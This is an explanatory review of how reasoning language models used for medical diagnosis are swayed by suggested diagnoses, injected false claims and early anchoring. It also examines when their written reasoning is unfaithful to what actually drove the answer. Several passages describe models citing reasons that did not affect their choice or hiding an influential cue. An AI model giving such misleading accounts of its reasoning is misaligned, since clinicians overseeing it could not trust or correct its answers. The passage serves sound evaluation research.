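# Cognitive biases and false consistency in reasoning models used for medical decisions

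## Reasoning models, cognitive biases and the meaning of false consistency

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers now test such models on diagnosis and treatment advice. Much of their appeal is that a doctor can read the steps and judge whether the conclusion follows. But a model's answer can shift with an early guess, a colleague's suggestion or the wording of the case, much as a clinician's judgement can. Its written reasoning can also appear to show how it reached the answer when it does not.

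Neither fault necessarily shows up in an exam score. Most of the experiments use MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which Jin and colleagues published in 2021. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, for example, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used 150 randomly chosen MedQA questions, each a short patient history with five possible answers. The experiments in *Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* instead use 512 of MedQA's clinical reasoning cases without the answer options, so the model has to name the diagnosis itself. In both formats the score only counts correct answers, so it doesn't show why the model chose an answer or whether one more sentence in the history would have changed it.

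### A constructed case

The following case is hypothetical and does not come from a dataset. A patient arrives at an emergency department with breathlessness and pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain that gets worse when breathing in. One calf is swollen, and the patient recently took a long flight. The triage note reads "anxious, previous panic attacks".

The right diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, usually after breaking off from a deep vein in the leg. The tempting diagnosis is a panic attack, which could explain the breathlessness and chest pain but not the swollen calf. The triage note is true and somewhat relevant, because people who have had panic attacks are more likely to have another. A doctor or a model may reasonably consider it, but would be wrong to let it outweigh a swollen calf after a long flight.

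### From case to trace to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Given the constructed case and a request for a diagnosis, a reasoning model first produces its reasoning trace, the text of the intermediate steps. The trace might list the symptoms, propose a panic attack, come to the calf and turn to embolism. The answer follows by the same procedure. With c for the case, r for the trace and a for the answer:

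P(r, a | c) = P(r | c) × P(a | c, r)

The first factor is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the trace, each conditioned on the case and the tokens before it.

In the second factor, the answer depends on r, so the trace can affect the answer. For example, a trace that ends on "embolism" makes "pulmonary embolism" a likely answer. Researchers can use this dependence by editing a trace and restarting the model from the edited text. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* explains that the model cannot distinguish the edited text from its own.

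But c is still in the second factor. The triage note remains in the input while the model writes its answer, so it can raise the probability of "panic attack" even if the trace never mentions it. The note can also act earlier, through P(r | c), by making some steps more likely than others. An unmentioned note may therefore be why a trace discusses the breathlessness at length and the calf only briefly.

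The computation behind each token is also much richer than the token. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, process information along many paths at once, whereas a trace is a single line of text. One example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found something like a lookup table for rough sums working alongside features that do the addition, but when they asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues caution that such mechanistic evidence comes mainly from smaller models. A 2025 study gives a cruder indication for larger ones. It found, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), that between 30%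 and 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions. The proportion for clinical cases could well differ.

How much of the trace outsiders can read also varies, since some providers show all of it and others show only a summary. Many models also give an explanation alongside the answer, which they may write after choosing the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) treats traces, summaries and after-the-fact explanations as separate aids that users rely on when deciding whether to trust an answer. The term "stated reasoning" covers any reasons a model gives, whether in a trace or in an explanation alongside the answer.

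A summary can leave out things that the trace contains, which matters when someone is looking for omissions. If the summary for the constructed case leaves out the triage note, the trace may still have mentioned it. Missing traces also limit what researchers can conclude. The clinical evaluation in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* found far less anchoring in one DeepSeek model than in another built on the same base, but reported the difference only as an association, partly because there were no internal traces to examine. Napitu and McClure (2026), who studied medical explanations from three widely used closed models, could only change the input and observe the output.

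### Cognitive bias, anchoring and framing

In the medical literature, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgement, as measured by logic or statistics. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) report in *Clarifying the muddle* that researchers have identified more than a hundred in medicine, but they dispute the common view that all of them do harm. A doctor in a crowded emergency department who recognises appendicitis from its textbook pattern is taking a shortcut. This is usually right, but it fails when a patient's appendicitis looks like something else.

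Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information or a first diagnosis, and revising too little afterwards. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) provides the clinical example closest to the constructed case. It covers 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the reason recorded at triage, before a physician saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for clinical differences, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism less often in those visits than in the others (8.8% against 13.4%), and took about 15 minutes longer to order the test when they did. Yet almost the same share of both groups had an embolism diagnosed within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%).

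The label seems to have lowered suspicion without indicating a lower risk. But the study is observational. Patients may have described their trouble as heart failure to both the nurse and the physician, or the nurse may have known something missing from the records, so Ly and colleagues claim only that the pattern is consistent with anchoring.

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording changes a decision even though the relevant facts stay the same. A 90% chance of surviving an operation is a 10% chance of dying from it, but people do not treat the two alike. In the experiment reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the outcomes as probabilities of living, and others read them as probabilities of dying.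 Surgery was substantially more attractive to those who read the probabilities of living, including the physicians.

When applied to a model, "cognitive bias" describes a pattern in its outputs and doesn't imply human psychology. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) write that a model's errors can resemble a clinician's anchoring, but arise from statistical correlations in training data and limits of the architecture, not from the emotions or memory lapses that affect people. In an example from *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, a patient with known epilepsy collapses and the ECG shows complete heart block, but the model answers "seizure".

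The label "anchoring" can be contentious even for human doctors. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that a suggested diagnosis, unlike an arbitrary number, gives the doctor a hypothesis as well as a starting point. A doctor who then clings to that hypothesis may be showing confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The influence of the triage note in the constructed case could be described as either bias. With a model, we observe that the answer moved towards the early information, and "anchoring" is a name for that movement.

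Researchers can test a model for cognitive bias by adding a cue to a case, which is anything meant to sway the answer, such as a colleague's opinion or a hint. A paired test presents the same case with and without the cue, or in two wordings, and compares the answers. Because models usually pick tokens partly at random, an answer can also change when the question stays the same. Repeat-run disagreement is how often this happens, and researchers can attribute changes to the cue only if the paired test finds more change than that.

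### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation of the model's answer in the constructed case could convince every chest physician in the hospital and still have little to do with how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and assumes it gives the system's actual grounds. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in court, and the same seems true in a hospital.

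Two of their rules for testing follow from the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Readers should not rate faithfulness by how good an explanation looks. They need the explanation because they can't see how the model worked, so their ratings measure plausibility. A test also should not use the correct answer, because wrong answers need faithful explanations too.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Any explanation simplifies, so some mismatch with the model's actual reasoning is certain, and the practical question is how much occurs for a given model and task. Later figures fit this view. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports after-the-fact rationalisation at rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking mode on. The test questions were not clinical, and rates from one kind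 of test do not carry over to another.

Medical researchers often assume that a model's written intermediate steps, commonly called chain-of-thought, are a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought by the claims their authors made for it. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument relied on this assumption. The medical sample is small, but the proportion was 40%, compared with 21.7% for all the papers together.

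### What "false consistency" covers

"False consistency" has no settled definition. Most researchers write "unfaithful reasoning", or "post-hoc rationalisation" when the reasons seem to come after the choice. Related terms overlap. *Reasoning Consistency*, an online overview, defines the phrase as reasoning that is stable, valid and faithful. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) discusses a different danger, that a doctor may wrongly think a model is reliable because it gives the same wrong diagnosis however the question is phrased. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't examine a model's inner workings and only measure whether its outputs agree with one another. On that view, a test can show that an explanation doesn't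 fit the model's behaviour, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

In patient care, the most important sense of "false consistency" is stated reasoning that appears to support an answer that does not depend on it. The constructed case shows how this can happen.

Suppose the model answers "panic attack" and explains that rapid breathing can cause both breathlessness and chest pain, without mentioning the triage note. A researcher deletes the note, asks again several times, and now gets "pulmonary embolism". This shows that the note had changed the original answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of cases in which the stated reasoning mentions a cue such as this note, and it means little unless the denominator is given. If the rate covers all cases with a cue, it includes those in which the cue didn't change the answer, so there was no influence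 to disclose. A rate that covers only cases in which the cue changed the answer reflects more closely how often the model fails to disclose an influence.

**A model may cite reasons that don't affect its answer.** Suppose the model answers "pulmonary embolism" and cites the swollen calf. A removal test deletes a cited finding or reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same without the swollen calf, that finding may have had no influence. It may also have been one of several good reasons, since the flight and the pleuritic pain still point to a clot and a careful doctor might keep the diagnosis too. Bolla and colleagues ran such a test on six models, only one of which they describe as specialised for reasoning, and found that 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. They removed one concept at a time, so the test would count findings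 that back each other up as having no effect.

**Stable answers with shifting reasons.** Suppose a researcher gives the constructed case to the model ten times and it answers "pulmonary embolism" every time. One explanation rests on the calf and the flight, another on the chest pain, and a third on the breathlessness. Someone who reads only one of them will be more certain of the model's reasons than the ten together justify. In the same study by Bolla and colleagues, ten runs of a question mostly gave the same answer, but the lists of key factors from any two runs shared on average only 3% to 14% of their items, depending on the model. Different wording may explain some of the low overlap, if "calf swelling" and "leg oedema" count as different items. A model may also reach the same answer in different ways, in which case each explanation could be faithful to its own run.

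The trace and the answer can also contradict each other openly. For example, the trace goes through the calf, the flight and the pain and concludes that the patient has a pulmonary embolism, but the answer line reads "panic attack". The two don't even appear consistent. The contradiction is still evidence that the answer did not follow from the trace, but a reader can find it without an experiment, whereas the hidden forms can be found only by changing the case or the trace and running the model again.

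### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Soundness and faithfulness are separate properties of reasoning. Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful trace: the steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them and not on something else, no critical factor may be missing, and the reasoning should be sound. They add that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that exception. If a trace is supposed to report what happened, soundness can't be a requirement, because an accurate report of a bad decision will include the bad reasoning behind it.

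| | Faithful: the answer depends on the stated reasons | Unfaithful: the answer depends on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The trace weighs the calf, the flight and the pleuritic pain and concludes "pulmonary embolism". Without those findings the model no longer gives that answer. | The trace contains the same good argument. The answer comes from a learned association between "long flight" and embolism, and stays the same when the other findings go. |
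| **Flawed reasoning** | The trace cites the previous panic attacks, dismisses the calf as incidental and concludes "panic attack". Without the triage note the answer becomes "pulmonary embolism". | The trace blames rapid breathing and omits the triage note. The answer is "panic attack", and without the note it becomes "pulmonary embolism". |

The trace in the lower left cell shows bad medical reasoning, but it accurately records a biased process, so a doctor can see the mistake and overrule it. Readers tend to misjudge this cell, and a doctor may conclude from the bad reasoning that the model's explanations are worthless. In the lower right cell the bias is the same, but the text does not help the doctor see it. The problem in the upper right cell is even harder to catch, because both the diagnosis and the argument are correct. It shows up when the next patient has the swollen calf and the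 chest pain but has not been on a plane.

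## Testing whether a suggested diagnosis changes the answer

A paired test on the constructed case can show whether the triage note affected that one diagnosis. To find out how often suggestions sway a model, a researcher needs many cases, each with a cue that suggests a wrong diagnosis.

### The paired test step by step

The usual material is a set of multiple-choice questions with one correct option each. For every case the researcher picks a wrong option as the target, and the model answers three times:

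1. the plain case, without a suggestion
2. the same case with a cue towards the target, such as "a colleague thinks this is a panic attack"
3. the plain case again, word for word

The third run measures repeat-run disagreement, the noise that the change between the first two has to exceed.

In a hypothetical test of 200 cases, a model gets 160 right on the first plain run. With the cue, it switches to the target in 48 of those 160 cases and to another wrong option in 8. Of the 40 cases it first got wrong, it now gets 6 right, chooses the target in 24 and chooses another wrong option in 10. On the plain repeat, it switches to the target in 4 of the 160 cases, although nobody suggested it.

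| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | accuracy on plain cases minus accuracy with the cue | 80% − 55% = 25 points |
| Flip rate | cases right when plain but wrong with the cue, divided by cases right when plain | 56 / 160 = 35% |
| Flip rate towards the target | cases right when plain that move to the target with the cue, divided by cases right when plain | 48 / 160 = 30% |
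| The same rate on the plain repeat | cases right at first that move to the target without a cue, divided by cases right at first | 4 / 160 = 2.5% |
| Excess | flip rate towards the target minus its rate on the repeat | 44 / 160 = 27.5% |
| Bias-aligned share of errors | wrong answers that match the target, divided by all wrong answers with the cue | 72 / 90 = 80% |

A bias-aligned error is a wrong answer that matches the option the cue pointed to. The best estimate of the cue's effect is the excess of 27.5%, or 44 cases, but we can't tell which 44 because some of the 48 might have moved without the cue. With only 160 cases, the estimate is also subject to sampling error, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 20% to 35%.

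The drop in accuracy can hide most of the errors that added text causes, because the text also corrects some wrong answers. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added false claims to 10,932 medical questions and tested eleven model configurations. In one version, every option came with a supporting sentence, which was true for the correct option and false for the others. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but 18.7% of the answers that were correct on the original question became wrong.

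The flip rate has a different weakness. It counts only the cases that the model got right the first time, and the model got some of those right by luck. If a model picks the right option for a case in six runs out of ten, that case will sometimes be counted, and the model will then get it wrong in four out of ten repeats even without a suggested diagnosis.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured how often answers change without a cue in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B), a small open reasoning model. They took 444 questions that the model had first answered correctly and looked at its further answers to the same plain questions. Of these answers, 20.5% were wrong, and 5.2% matched the option that the cue would have named. With a cue, 69.4% or 86.0% of its answers moved to that option, depending on the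 kind of cue. The effect is far larger than the noise, but the noise is still large enough that researchers need to subtract it, using 20.5% if they count every wrong answer and 5.2% if they count only answers that match the cued option.

The bias-aligned share also needs a baseline. The plain run can provide one, since it shows what share of the wrong answers fall on the target without any cue. With four options, that share may be more than the third expected from evenly spread errors, because test designers often choose a tempting wrong option as the target.

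### When following a suggestion is reasonable

A colleague's opinion is evidence, so a doctor or model that gave no weight to an experienced colleague's disagreement would be reasoning badly. Whether a changed answer shows bias depends on how far the answer should have moved, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule if the probabilities are known.

Suppose a model, from the case alone, gives option A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, C 0.1 and D 0.1. A colleague who is right 70% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, says B. The colleague would say B with probability 0.7 if B were right, and with probability 0.1 if any other option were right. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives:

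- A: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- B: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- C: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- D: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

These add up to 0.22, so the new probability of B is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64, and A falls to about 0.27. The model should now answer B. If the correct answer is A, a paired test will record this sensible revision as a flip towards the cue.

The result depends on how sure the model was and how reliable the colleague is. With these starting probabilities, B overtakes A if the colleague is right more than half the time. If the model had instead given A 0.9, B 0.05 and the other two 0.025 each, the same colleague would raise B only to about 0.27. A colleague would then have to be right about 86% of the time to justify a switch. With the original probabilities, two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time and reach B independently would raise it from 0.2 to about 0.92.

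Independence also matters when there is only one colleague. A colleague who has examined the patient adds new evidence, but the opinion of one who has only read the same notes partly repeats evidence the model has already counted, so the calculation gives that opinion too much weight.

A doctor may still need to act on the less likely diagnosis. Suppose A is pulmonary embolism and B is a panic attack. After the colleague speaks, panic attack is the likelier diagnosis, but a 27% chance of a clot in the lung is still a strong reason to order a scan. A multiple-choice test records only one letter, so its results don't show whether a model would still order the scan or no longer considers embolism at all.

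The Bayesian objection justifies a switch only when the model was really uncertain. Exam questions are supposed to contain enough facts to settle on one option, and if a model chooses that option in all ten runs without a suggestion, a later switch is much harder to justify.

### What a test must control

In most paired tests, the "colleague" always suggests a wrong option, but nothing indicates this to the model. To find out whether deference does harm overall, researchers also need to test correct suggestions. When the suggestion was correct, every model Linzmayer and Elhadad tested chose the correct option more than 88% of the time.

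Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often a source must be right before deferring to it raises a model's average score. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 78.1% on the plain questions and 44.0% when an added sentence asserted a wrong answer. If it scores 88% when the added sentence asserts the correct answer, the source must be right about 78% of the time. R1-14B scored 47.4% on the plain questions and 13.4% with the wrong assertion, so under the same 88% assumption the source must be right only about 46% of the time. The same tendency to defer can therefore raise a weak model's average and lower a strong model's.

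The correct answer must also stay correct after the cue is added, and it may not if the cue is a new clinical claim rather than just an opinion. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers to check a sample of their questions. The reviewers judged that the correct answer still held after the claim was added in 84.3% of 89 completed reviews, and that the original question had one clear best answer in 86.5%. Some of the switches the benchmark counts as errors may therefore be defensible.

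The two versions should differ only in the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad reused the false claims from MedMisBench but kept the instruction identical in every condition, unlike the original evaluation. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's flip rate was 36.1% in the original evaluation and 19.3% in theirs. They used only three of MedMisBench's five question groups, so the change in instruction may not explain the whole gap, but readers should be wary of treating either rate as a fixed property of the model.

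Even when a test meets these conditions, researchers still need a rough idea of how much weight the suggestion deserves. They can state the source's reliability in the prompt, or use a source that plainly knows nothing about the case. Repeated runs without the suggestion then give a rough measure of how firmly the model held its first answer. None of the large studies controls for all of this, so their flip rates measure how often a suggestion changes the answer, and only some of those changes are clearly due to bias.

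### How far suggestions move the answer

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) built the best-known early test, BiasMedQA, from 1,273 MedQA questions in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*. They added a sentence naming a wrong option and wrote seven versions of it, each imitating a bias known from clinical practice. One version stated that the model had recently diagnosed the condition in a similar patient, another that most of its colleagues believed in the wrong option, and a third that the patient was convinced of it. The other four appealed to the model's own initial confidence, what doctors most often diagnose, the hospital's habits and the patient's cultural background.

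The six models included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because none of the six was a reasoning model and the prompt told them to reply with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. GPT-4 scored 72.7% on the plain questions. The sentence about colleagues lowered its accuracy by 14.0%, but the one about its own initial confidence lowered it by only 0.2%, a difference of two or three questions that could easily be noise. GPT-3.5 started at 49.7%, and its accuracy fell by 37.4% on average. That figure must be relative, because a fall of 37.4 points would have left an average of about 12%, below its worst score of 23.9%.

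Averaged over the models, the sentence about colleagues reduced accuracy the most (24.9%), followed by the one about what doctors most often diagnose (18.2%) and the one about a recent patient (12.9%). The sentence about the model's supposed initial confidence reduced it the least (8.1%). A careful reasoner would rank them as evidence in nearly the same order. The largest effects in BiasMedQA are therefore also the hardest to call errors, because the agreement of several colleagues and the frequency of a diagnosis both bear on what is wrong with the patient, whereas one recent case is very weak evidence.

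The journal version, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, reports that accuracy fell by 10% to 26% across models. It also describes the cues as simplistic and predicts that subtler biases in real practice would do more harm.

A later radiology experiment gives that prediction little support. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes how Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 400 board-style questions, half of them with images. Each question had four answer options and came in a plain version and three altered versions. One added a confident, expert-sounding statement (authority), one suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable (complexity), and one drew attention to a misleading fact (anchoring).

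| Average accuracy | Plain | Authority | Complexity | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 84.8% | 63.7% | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| Questions with images | 59.5% | 14.6% | 15.1% | 19.9% |

The blunt appeal to authority reduced accuracy the most, and the misleading fact reduced it the least. The complexity prompt is perhaps the clearest evidence of bias, because a preference for sophisticated answers gives almost no information about the patient, yet it lowered accuracy by 10 points on text questions and 44 on questions with images. On questions with images, average accuracy under all three prompts fell below the 25% expected from random guessing. Confusion alone would leave accuracy near 25%, so the prompts must have steered the models towards particular wrong options.

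Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, ran the test as a conversation. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases. The model being tested did not see the case and had to question the patient over three rounds before choosing one of four options. In the biased version, the patient believed throughout that a wrong option was correct, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the others.

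Six models from 2024 scored 7 to 39 percentage points lower than in conversations where the patient was unbiased. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 72.8% to 65.8%, GPT-4o from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%. Each figure is the mean of three runs with a standard deviation below one point, so variation between runs does not explain the drops. Individual answers may still have changed between runs, with the changes cancelling out in the mean.

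Zuo and colleagues also found that 81.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors matched the patient's belief, as did 46.7% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. They compare these shares with one third, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. But GPT-4o-mini had chosen the most tempting wrong option in each case as the patient's belief, so that option might have attracted nearly 46.7% of Gemini's errors anyway. The patient's bias also changed how the facts were presented to the model, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from a poorer history and how much from pressure to agree. Zuo and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test with an unusually stubborn patient, so it may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations.

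MedMisBench tests how newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to false information. In its main version, one false sentence supports a wrong option, for example by inventing an exception to a treatment rule. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the flip rate was 51.5%. In 45.4% of the cases first answered correctly, the models switched to the option that the sentence supported. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.1 percentage points of the flip rate to general instability caused by the misleading text, but ordinary disagreement between repeated runs could also produce such switches.

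Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences, so the models may have been responding to its style. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the sentences for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate hardly changed, going from 63.8% with the original sentences to 63.0% with the rewritten ones.

The flip rate depended heavily on the source of the false claim. It was 18.5% when the claim came from the patient, 69.5% when it came from a guideline, a discharge note or another authority, and 65.2% when it had no source. Trusting a guideline more than a patient's guess is reasonable. The result for unsourced claims is harder to defend, although exam questions normally contain only true statements, so a model may treat an unsourced sentence as one of the facts of the case.

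The clinical panel also reviewed 89 responses to questions containing a false claim. In 38.2% of them, the final answer was wrong, the model had adopted the claim, and the potential harm was serious. Because 84% of the answers in this sample were wrong, compared with an average of 62% across the eleven configurations, the 38.2% should not be read as a rate of harm in actual use.

MedMisBench contains only claims with some clinical content. To compare these with bare assertions, Linzmayer and Elhadad paired the benchmark's fabricated claim for each of 8,627 questions with a sentence that only named the same wrong option, such as "The correct answer is D", and kept the source the same.

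| Answers on the target option | Plain | Fabricated claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the fabricated claim, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4. One explanation is that a model can check a false clinical claim against its medical knowledge, which is greater in a stronger model, but can check a bare assertion only against the case. If so, accepting the fabricated claim is the clearer mistake, while the right response to the assertion depends on how far the model should trust the source. GPT-5.4's answers did vary with the source. The share matching the target rose by 71 percentage points when the assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 when it had no source, and only 4 when it came from the patient.

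### Whether reasoning models resist better

Reasoning models usually score higher than other models when a question includes a suggested diagnosis, but much of that lead already exists on questions without the suggestion. There is no consistent evidence that the suggestion affects them less.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* (2025) used BiasMedQA to compare Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning variants. Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.0 times as high with reasoning for Llama and 3.6 times as high for Qwen. A fourfold increase in odds would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 86%. But neither reasoning variant was consistently protected from the cues. Reasoning made Llama more vulnerable to the sentence about a recent patient (an odds ratio of 0.5) and the one about common diagnoses (0.6).

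If those two ratios measure how reasoning changed the effect of the cue, the findings are consistent. With the sentence about a recent patient included, the reasoning variant of Llama would still have had twice the ordinary model's odds of being right (4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0), but its odds would have fallen by a larger proportion than the ordinary model's.

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on current models, having run the same commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort. The flip rates measure how often a model changed its answer after a single false claim.

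| Model | Effort settings | Flip rate, lower effort | Flip rate, higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none, medium | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low, medium | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, high | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal, medium | 37.5% | 54.0% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly and made both Gemini models worse. Flash-Lite's flip rate rose to 54.0%, but part of that rise could come from a change in which questions were counted. Its plain accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.6% with more reasoning, so the second flip rate includes questions that it had previously got wrong and may have answered less securely. If all of those extra answers had flipped, and the rest had flipped as often as before, the rate would have reached only about 43%. The remaining rise suggests that the extra reasoning made the model easier to mislead.

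Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models, including many with a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off. They measured bias with MedARC-QA, 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The tendency to stick with a familiar solution is called the Einstellung effect. There is no version of the questions without the misleading pattern, so a wrong answer may come from either bias or missing knowledge.

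Random guessing scored 23%. Among the leading reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% and OpenAI's o3 scored 68%, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 34%. Merenda and colleagues conclude from all their benchmarks that training for reasoning helps most. On MedARC-QA, however, switching reasoning on lowered the scores of all seven Qwen3 models, including the 32-billion-parameter version, which fell from 52.7% to 45.0%. Of five DeepCogito models, three scored lower, one stayed the same and one improved. With only 100 questions, any single difference is weak evidence, and the models' results are not independent because they all answered the same questions. Still, the pattern does not support the idea that longer reasoning protects against a tempting answer.

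Two other results favour reasoning models. In the radiology experiment, questions with images affected the five non-reasoning models disproportionately. In the simulated consultations, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1% when the patient was biased, while GPT-4o lost 8.5 points. But o1-mini lost between 5.5 and 14.8 points when it judged consultations that other models had conducted. Its resistance seems to have depended partly on asking the questions itself, which a model reading someone else's notes can't do.

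The age of the models tested limits any general conclusion. BiasMedQA's original results come from 2023 models, and the simulated consultations used 2024 models, although they were published in June 2026. The follow-up study tested models from late 2024 and 2025, as did Merenda and colleagues. Only the two studies based on MedMisBench include models from 2026, the newest from April. They show that a recent reasoning model can still give up a correct answer because of one sentence. However, they tested each model family with only one or two settings, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ enough that a result for one provides little evidence about the other.

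## Anchoring on an early diagnosis

A case can mislead a model even when no colleague or hint suggests a diagnosis. In the constructed case, the triage note includes the words "previous panic attacks" but doesn't propose a diagnosis for the present visit. If the note comes first, those words may be enough for the model to bring up a panic attack in the opening lines of its trace.

### How a first diagnosis takes hold

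Once "panic attack" appears in the second line of the trace, it is part of the input for every later line. This probably makes steps that fit the diagnosis more likely, such as a remark that rapid breathing can cause chest pain. When the trace reaches the calf, the most likely continuation may be "probably a muscle strain from sitting on the flight", which mentions the calf without reconsidering the diagnosis.

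*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) describes a similar case, written for OncoRounds, a test in which models request results for patients with blood cancers. A 70-year-old man has a new nodule on his ankle. In its first step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, high on its list of diagnoses. It then took two of the man's drugs, co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, as signs of HIV. Doctors also prescribe both after chemotherapy or a transplant, which was the reason here. The man was HIV-negative, and his lymphoma had come back. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the nodule's dark brown colour was unusual for Kaposi sarcoma, but settled on that diagnosis anyway. The reasoning the models wrote may not be what determined their answers.

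### The constructed case in two orders

An order test presents the same facts in different sequences and compares the answers. One version of the constructed case puts the triage note before the breathlessness, the chest pain, the calf and the flight, and the other puts it after them. The order of the facts doesn't change the probability of an embolism, so a sound reasoner gives the same answer to both versions.

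Suppose embolism and panic attack start out equally likely. The triage note is four times as common with a panic attack, and the calf and the flight together are nine times as common with an embolism. The odds of embolism are then 1 × 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, regardless of the order in which the reasoner multiplies.

Now suppose that an anchored reasoner discounts any evidence against the diagnosis currently in the lead, using only the square root of its ratio:

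- Note first: 1/4 × √9 = 0.75, so the probability of embolism is 43% and the answer is "panic attack".
- Note last: 9 × √(1/4) = 4.5, so the probability is 82% and the answer is "pulmonary embolism".

With a real model, a researcher would run each version many times and compare how often the model answers "panic attack". The difference between versions has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same version. Its direction matters too, because a model that answers "panic attack" more often when the note comes last is giving too much weight to the latest information. If the model is wrong equally often in both orders, it may still be giving the note too much weight, but an order test can't show it. The order also mustn't carry information of its own, as it would if doctors tended to begin with what worried them most.

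When the whole case is in the prompt, the model has processed the information about the calf before it writes a word. In a conversation, it may commit to a diagnosis before anyone mentions the calf, and its early guesses then stay in the text. Conversations are therefore a harder test of anchoring, and they are also closer to clinical practice.

### Three faults that look alike

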